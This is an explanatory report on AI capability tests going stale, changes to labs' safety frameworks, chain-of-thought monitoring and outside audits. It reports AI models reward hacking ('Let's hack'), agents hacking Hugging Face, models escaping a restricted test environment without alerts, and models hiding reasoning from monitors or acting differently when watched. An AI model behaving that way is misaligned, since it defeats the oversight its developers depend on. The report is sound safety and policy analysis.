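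They can also rely more on judgement. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement mainly on one task, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. This is probably an honest account of the evidence, but such judgements are much harder to write into a rule than a test score.

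### How quickly a test runs out

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If models can now do tasks of h hours and a test's longest tasks take L hours, the test will last about

3.6 × log₂(L/h) months.

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from one hour to 16 in 14.4 months. The real dates fit this well. Models could do tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and on 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Doubling the length of the longest tasks would have kept the measurements reliable for another 3.6 months.

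The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of it have changed. METR first estimated seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update. Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the usual figure was about four months by the time of the November report.

| Doubling time | Time from 1-hour to 16-hour tasks | Growth in task length over two years |
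|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 16 months | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | 14 months | 102-fold |

At the latest pace, a regulator who sets a threshold at tasks that take people one hour and reviews it two years later will find models doing tasks that take about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, though that doesn't make the models a hundred times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

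Forecasts have often been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked too cautious. But the 95 percent confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model failed few of METR's tasks, and METR needs a good number of failures to estimate the task length at which success drops to half.

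METR (2026) warned of this in January, when it said that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In March, METR (2026) added that none of its roughly 230 tasks took longer than 30 hours, and that a different but reasonable choice of curve could lower recent time horizons by up to 35 percent.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's data are therefore good enough to plan how often to replace a test, but a legal duty that began at a time horizon of exactly 16 hours would depend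 on an estimate that could easily be off by half.

METR added much longer tasks for the November update. Faisal reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Such tasks are expensive to prepare. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of expert work, and the next set, with tasks twice as long, would take 6,400. If testers keep up with the models this way, the cost of timing people also doubles every 3.6 months.

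METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tests can still measure improvement, but people have to grade them, which is slow and leaves the results more open to dispute.

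### Britain's simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

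The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it. On 1 December, eight months after the first result, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, 11 for one and 12 for the other. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

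If hacking ability grows at the pace METR measured on its own tasks, models will improve by a factor of 2.6 during five months of work on a test, so a range designed to be just beyond today's models would be too easy on the day it opened. The institute's estimates for cybersecurity have changed as quickly as METR's. In November 2025 it thought the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and then two new models beat that trend as well. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

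Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that in the Zero Energy test, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. It also doesn't show the hardest network these models could defeat.

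The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so it also went from impossible to easy in one generation. A test that counts only complete success gives little warning of such a jump, but tests with several levels of difficulty can give more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives these success rates on FrontierCyber, the firm's set of challenges on real software and hardware.

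| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models still struggle with the Elite challenges. But the older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and the newer one did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for AI, so success at one level is a poor guide to how soon models will succeed at the next.

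### Best and reliable performance

Tests of dangerous capabilities mainly measure a model's best performance, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Someone who relies on a model for a job such as checking another model's work needs it to succeed every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming.

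The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure.

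If a model answered correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only

0.97¹⁶ = 61 percent

of the time. The real scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

Measuring how consistently models succeed can keep a nearly saturated test useful for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter consistency measure. However, consistency is the wrong measure for many dangers, because a model that breaks into a network on only one attempt in ten is still a serious threat.

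This test aged quickly too. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a small panel had got wrong at least once, and they finished collecting questions in July 2026. When they published the results in November, 16 of the 18 models they had tested were newer than the questions. Many models could probably answer most of the questions from the start, so not all of the high scores reflect progress since July.

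High scores also don't translate directly into useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. None met the standard it expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Policymakers who use METR's measure to predict job losses could therefore be badly wrong, even if it is a fair warning about hacking, where the tasks are closer to those in the test.

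### What outlasts the tests

METR's chart now has established users, who have a reason to keep quoting a familiar number. The chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available" for projecting towards very capable AI. In May, METR itself added a new model to the chart on the same day it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

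METR's time-horizon estimates rest on fewer tasks than many people who use them probably realise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' time horizons fell in 2025. METR had published the topics of these tasks, so a company could train for them, even unintentionally, much as carmakers prepared for a driving cycle they knew in advance. Replacing tasks regularly makes this harder.

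But testers also have a reason to leave a test unchanged, because people want to compare this year's model with last year's. When METR added tasks to its test set in January 2026, it kept the same method and continued to publish the older results. Progress still looked considerably faster with the new tasks. Testers can connect an old set to a new one by running the same models on both, as regulators did with the two European emissions tests. This works only while some models fall in the range that both sets can measure, so testers have to do it before the old set is saturated.

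Even a good connection doesn't ensure that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree represents the same amount of extra heat. Keeping an old test therefore preserves less comparability than it seems to.

Shared software can also stay in place. The AI Security Institute gives away a tool called optstop, which stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. New tests take less work with such tools, because testers only have to write the tasks. But one mistake in a shared tool can affect many organisations' results at once, like a software fault in all four channels of a reactor protection system. The environment that contains a model during a test can also go out of date. The institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent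 during a routine cyber test, and in October 2026 it described unfinished security improvements to its test environment.

An expired test causes less trouble when a policy isn't tied to it. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level describes what a model can do to real systems and doesn't mention a particular test, so the company can change tests without changing the definition, much as websites could stop using SHA-1 without a new kind of certificate. A policy that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50 percent on a named test would soon cover every new model, including harmless ones, and the company would be tempted to ignore it.

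### Revising the safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since made major revisions, much faster than any regulator in the older cases did.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed tests. At the pace METR now reports, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months and threefold in six. The longer interval therefore gives significantly less warning, though careful tests every six months may still be better than rushed ones every three.

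Other revisions changed which dangers the companies track. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category under its framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so their opposite decisions suggest that the evidence was far from settling which risks to track.

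The most disputed changes concern what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. It argued that pausing would do little good while others carried on.

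Companies have a good case for being able to revise these frameworks quickly. The first versions came out before anyone had much experience with dangerous models. If changing a framework had required legislation, it would have relied on saturated tests for most of the time it was in use. It might also have kept early mistakes about which dangers matter.

Critics reply that a company can weaken a commitment just when it becomes expensive to keep. The same company usually writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides when to release the model, and every month of delay costs it money. OpenAI's clause about competitors also resembles the carmakers' problem, in which no company could afford to be stricter alone. If each developer may relax its safeguards because another has, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

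Both sides are partly right, because these revisions change both the tests and the company's promises about what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Tests need to be easy to replace because they go out of date within months. Promises don't go out of date as tests do, and a promise means little if the company can change it after seeing the results. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows tenfold in a year, so an annual review is too slow for the tests. The 30 days start when the change is made, so a company can also loosen a promise, release the model and explain afterwards.

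## Monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning

Developers run most capability tests before they release a model, but they can also look for misbehaviour while a model is working by monitoring its written reasoning. This reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A second AI model usually reads it, because there is too much text for people to check. The method only works if the text contains signs of what the model is doing, and in some of the newest models it contains fewer of them. Testers can see when a capability test is saturated, but when a monitor flags nothing, they cannot easily tell whether it missed misbehaviour or there was none.

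### Why people can read it

A language model writes one token at a time, passing information once through a fixed stack of layers for each token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to go through the text, much as a person doing long multiplication writes down the carried digits. People can usually follow this text because models learn to write from human writing.

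Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, made the case for monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that monitoring can work because a model has to write its reasoning down on hard enough tasks and often does so on easier ones too. The need to write is a much more reliable basis for monitoring than the habit, since a model could stop writing out its reasoning on easier tasks without losing any ability. It was unclear how much of monitors' success so far had depended on each.

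Training methods have also helped monitoring, because developers reward reasoning models mainly for their final answers. A model can therefore learn to keep bad intentions out of its answers while still writing about them in its reasoning. Some models that cheated on tasks first wrote "Let's hack". *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, includes the reasoning of an agent that cheated on a task to fix a small code repository.

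### What a monitor can establish

Written reasoning that sets out a plan to cheat is good evidence that the model plans to cheat, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have done the relevant thinking without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues warned that monitoring could create "a false sense of safety" on tasks that don't require written reasoning.

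The problem extends beyond easy tasks, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates. The paper separates the questions a monitor might have to answer, such as which steps a model took and why it gave a particular answer. A model might need to write out the steps of a calculation but never mention the hint that made it prefer one result. Brodsky (2026) says in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can also fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Monitoring the reasoning would be most useful in those cases, because a monitor that sees only the model's actions has little evidence of a problem.

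*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, measures success with

score = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases passed.

A monitor that flags 90 percent of bad cases and passes 95 percent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero. But when misbehaviour is rare, a monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If 100 runs in a million are bad, the first monitor catches 90 of them and flags about 50,000 harmless runs. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again.

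### How the foundation is shifting

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile and described several ways to lose it. Heavy reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from ordinary language. Developers might grade the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite, and so teach models to write what the grader rewards. Training on the final answers could have a similar but weaker effect, because much of the same network produces both the reasoning and the answers. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing it out. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewarding the wrong thing in training can also make the reasoning harder to monitor.

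Developers can also grade the reasoning by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had done this in some of its training and presented evidence that the grading had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

But models can become harder to monitor without any such mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied models' abilities to reason without writing the reasoning down and to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which make monitoring harder. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control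 over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers build more intelligent ones. Better pretraining is one of the main ways to improve a model, so readable reasoning can become less useful even if no developer decides to give it up.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had predicted such a decline in May 2026, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute tested how difficult a maths problem could be before models needed to write out steps to solve it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved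 problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

These results weaken the argument from necessity, since a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning depends less on writing. But the results for mathematics may not apply to other tasks, and planning a long cyberattack may still require a lot of writing.

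The developers report similar changes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's finding that Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but said its reasoning was still legible and informative. It also found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than an earlier Gemini model, so the decline is not uniform.

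### Why nobody may notice the loss

People who run a monitor see its alerts, and

alerts = cases of misbehaviour × share the monitor catches.

Suppose a company's models misbehave 200 times a month and its monitor catches 90 percent of these cases, producing 180 genuine alerts. The company then deploys a new model, and genuine alerts fall to 90. The new model may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave as often as before while the monitor catches only 45 percent of cases. The alerts alone can't show which has happened, and the company has an incentive to prefer the first explanation. Both changes may also be happening at once. Mills (2026) wrote in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor.

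Unlike old radar equipment, a reasoning monitor doesn't get harder to run each year. The software keeps running, staff keep reviewing alerts, and the monitor still catches careless misbehaviour. It can therefore fail while appearing to work, as Europe's emissions test did. Researchers could compare that test's results with fuel records from the road, but a company has no independent record of the misbehaviour its monitor missed, unless the damage comes to light some other way.

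Meanwhile, reliance on the method is growing. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while its reasoning monitor was not running, and the company said the monitor would probably have caught them. It then expanded its monitoring, which required about 20 percent more computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This was a sensible response, but OpenAI released Astra in September, so it was investing more in monitoring as its newest model became harder to monitor.

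Safety arguments may be harder to change than software. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument of the kind that nuclear and aviation companies make. Wang and colleagues describe monitorability as "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases in the same post in which they predict its decline. Monitorability includes watching models' actions and internal activity, so it could survive the loss of readable text. But once a regulator or a board has accepted an argument that relies on reading the text, the company has to reopen that argument to admit that the text no longer provides enough information. Owners of nuclear plants kept analogue controls partly to avoid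 reopening an approval.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can try to preserve monitorability. Korbak and colleagues suggested considering it when choosing an architecture, and returning to an earlier version of a model if training makes its reasoning less useful for monitoring. Developers can also hide the reasoning from graders. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that explicit training could improve monitorability, even in models where it had already degraded. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

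Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can cost more. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing, and OpenAI calls the extra cost a monitorability tax. If the smaller model cost a third as much per token but wrote five times as many tokens, each answer would cost 67 percent more. Davies and Bearman note that each developer may hesitate to pay such costs without assurance that its competitors will pay them too. Bad publicity has not been enough to solve this problem. OpenAI's report on Astra attracted a lot of criticism, but the company released the model anyway.

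Korbak and colleagues had a different reservation about preserving readable reasoning in every case. A firm promise never to train the reasoning directly would rule out training that might sometimes make a model much safer.

### Preparing a successor

Developers can instead treat the method as temporary and fund a replacement while the current one still works. One candidate is the activation probe, a small program that checks the numbers inside a model for warning signs and doesn't rely on what the model writes. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* complained in September that OpenAI had no promising backup and used no such methods. By the end of October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers, automated investigations and human responders. Several layers could still miss the same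 problem if they read the same text.

Monitors can instead watch only a model's actions, but recent models are getting better at evading this kind of monitoring too. 凤凰网 reported that in UK AISI's most weakly defended simulation, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave a restricted environment succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model still refused to try in 64 percent of its runs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

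It would therefore be a mistake to abandon written reasoning now, or to wait until it fails before funding the alternatives. Researchers can run a successor, such as a probe, in parallel with written reasoning and see whether it raises an alarm in cases where the text reveals misbehaviour. They can make that comparison only while the text is still informative.

### What could serve as a retirement signal

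Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators: what access outsiders have to the reasoning and to relevant details of the architecture, how readable the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's actual reasoning, what share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading the reasoning adds to monitoring actions alone. They found that no leading developer reports all five, although at least one developer has reported each indicator.

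The last indicator, which they call uplift, comes closest to a retirement signal, but it is not enough by itself, as this table of invented figures shows.

| Situation | Caught from actions alone | Caught with reasoning as well | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is informative | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Reasoning has lost its value | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Other monitoring has improved | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

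In the last two situations the uplift is the same, but the developer should respond differently to each. If the reasoning has lost its value, the developer has lost a safeguard and should restrict what the model may do until another is in place. If other monitoring has improved, the developer can drop the method with little loss. A rule for retiring the method should therefore use the overall catch rate as well as the uplift.

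Measuring how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down could give earlier warning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers would have to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. If the easiest catastrophic task took an hour of reasoning, a model that could do only 6 minutes of reasoning without writing it down would leave a tenfold margin, but one that could do 40 minutes would leave a margin of only 1.5. Nobody has established how much reasoning such a task takes, and the amount probably differs between dangers.

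How well models can control their own text is a less reliable signal. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this control with six tests of monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the test. All such tests can also mislead if models behave differently when they know someone is watching, which UK AISI has sometimes observed. Replaying old incidents doesn't solve this, because it shows only whether the monitor still recognises the older models' reasoning, not whether a new model would write anything comparable.

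Outsiders can rarely check the results. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets behind OpenAI's tests, but running them properly requires a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI gives ordinary customers only summaries, as Ansari found, and some of Anthropic's most capable models omit the reasoning by default. Companies have reason to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on the text. A few have given METR access to raw reasoning under agreed terms.

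No leading developer appears to have committed publicly to a score at which it would stop counting written reasoning as a safeguard. OpenAI has come closest, by proposing that competing developers adopt shared safety checks, the first of which would concern how well people can monitor a model. But the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A developer can't set an end date eight years in advance, as NIST did for SHA-1, because nobody can predict exactly when written reasoning will stop being useful. It would instead have to publish a condition, such as a minimum catch rate and uplift for every new model, and say before testing what it would do if a model fell short.

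## Outside audits and technical standards for AI

Most developers show outsiders little of their models' raw reasoning, so the public largely has to take their word that their safeguards work. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six of the biggest AI companies promised to let auditors check, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

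*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that sets out four layers of checks. Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should test those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. A committee of independent directors should then receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

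The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
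| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal to each company, so two companies could both pass their audits even if one had much weaker controls.

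Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain business from stricter requirements. But the question is fair, because there is still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

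OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and said that this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this claim plausible but noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements give them less access than that, so the accord apparently requires less than OpenAI had already promised.

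### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, also reviews developers' own safety arguments, including Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers three dangers: misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend; AI that automates research; and chemical and biological weapons.

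On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned, Anthropic expects that its monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the harm. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

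Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

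A conclusion that depends on limited abilities may not last long. In simplified form,

risk = chance of misalignment × chance that the model could cause a catastrophe × chance that safeguards fail.

Multiplying invented values of 10, 5 and 50 percent gives a risk of 0.25 percent. If the next model is ten times as likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2.5 percent, even if its training and safeguards are just as good. METR published its review about three months after the date it covered. At the pace METR reports, the length of tasks that models can complete nearly doubles in that time.

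Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. METR also disagreed with Anthropic earlier in 2026, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

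METR has since gained much more access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team on 15 October, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

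Readers can't check much of the evidence behind these newer findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The extra access probably made METR's conclusions more reliable, but it also made them harder for others to verify.

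More access can create other problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people and that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. But he warned that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may befriend them and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

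Models may also behave differently for auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones do not.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

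Auditors can compare companies more easily if they judge them all by the same written standard. The European Union is developing such standards for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Companies don't have to follow these harmonised standards, but the standards gain legal weight in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their joint AI committee drafts it.
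2. National standards bodies and others comment on the draft in a public enquiry. Normally a formal vote follows.
3. The Commission checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.
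5. Companies build their procedures around the standard, auditors turn it into checklists, and insurers and customers can require it in contracts.

A company can comply without following the standard, but then it has to prove that its approach satisfies the law. Suppose following the standard costs €200,000, while a newer method that catches more problems costs €150,000. If convincing the authorities that the newer method is good enough costs another €100,000, the company will choose the standard. For some biometric systems, the Act lets a company assess itself only if it has applied the standards; otherwise it must pay an outside body. The owners of American nuclear plants had a similar reason to keep their approved analogue controls.

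The first standards are late. In May 2023, the European Commission requested them by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish them by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission will then check them, according to its *General FAQ*. Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered.

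The delay led the Commission to propose in November 2025 that the legal duties for high-risk systems be postponed until standards or other guidance were ready. The duties would start no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Under the October 2025 measures, a small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, CEN and CENELEC will skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Their committee is to start preparing that version immediately after publishing the first. This plan is sensible, and better than the one for Europe's old emissions test, which had no successor in preparation for most of its life. But CEN and CENELEC set no date for finishing the second version, which won't bring a presumption of conformity until the Commission has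 checked it. Until then, companies can rely on the first version even if the comments identified faults in it.

Regular reviews are far apart. CEN and CENELEC review their standards at least every five years, and the European Commission must report on the EU AI Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that.

Outsiders have also struggled to see what the standards will require. According to the AI Standards Hub, getting a clear picture once meant having insider access to committee meetings or searching through minutes and draft work programmes. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed an exchange with the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the AI committee.

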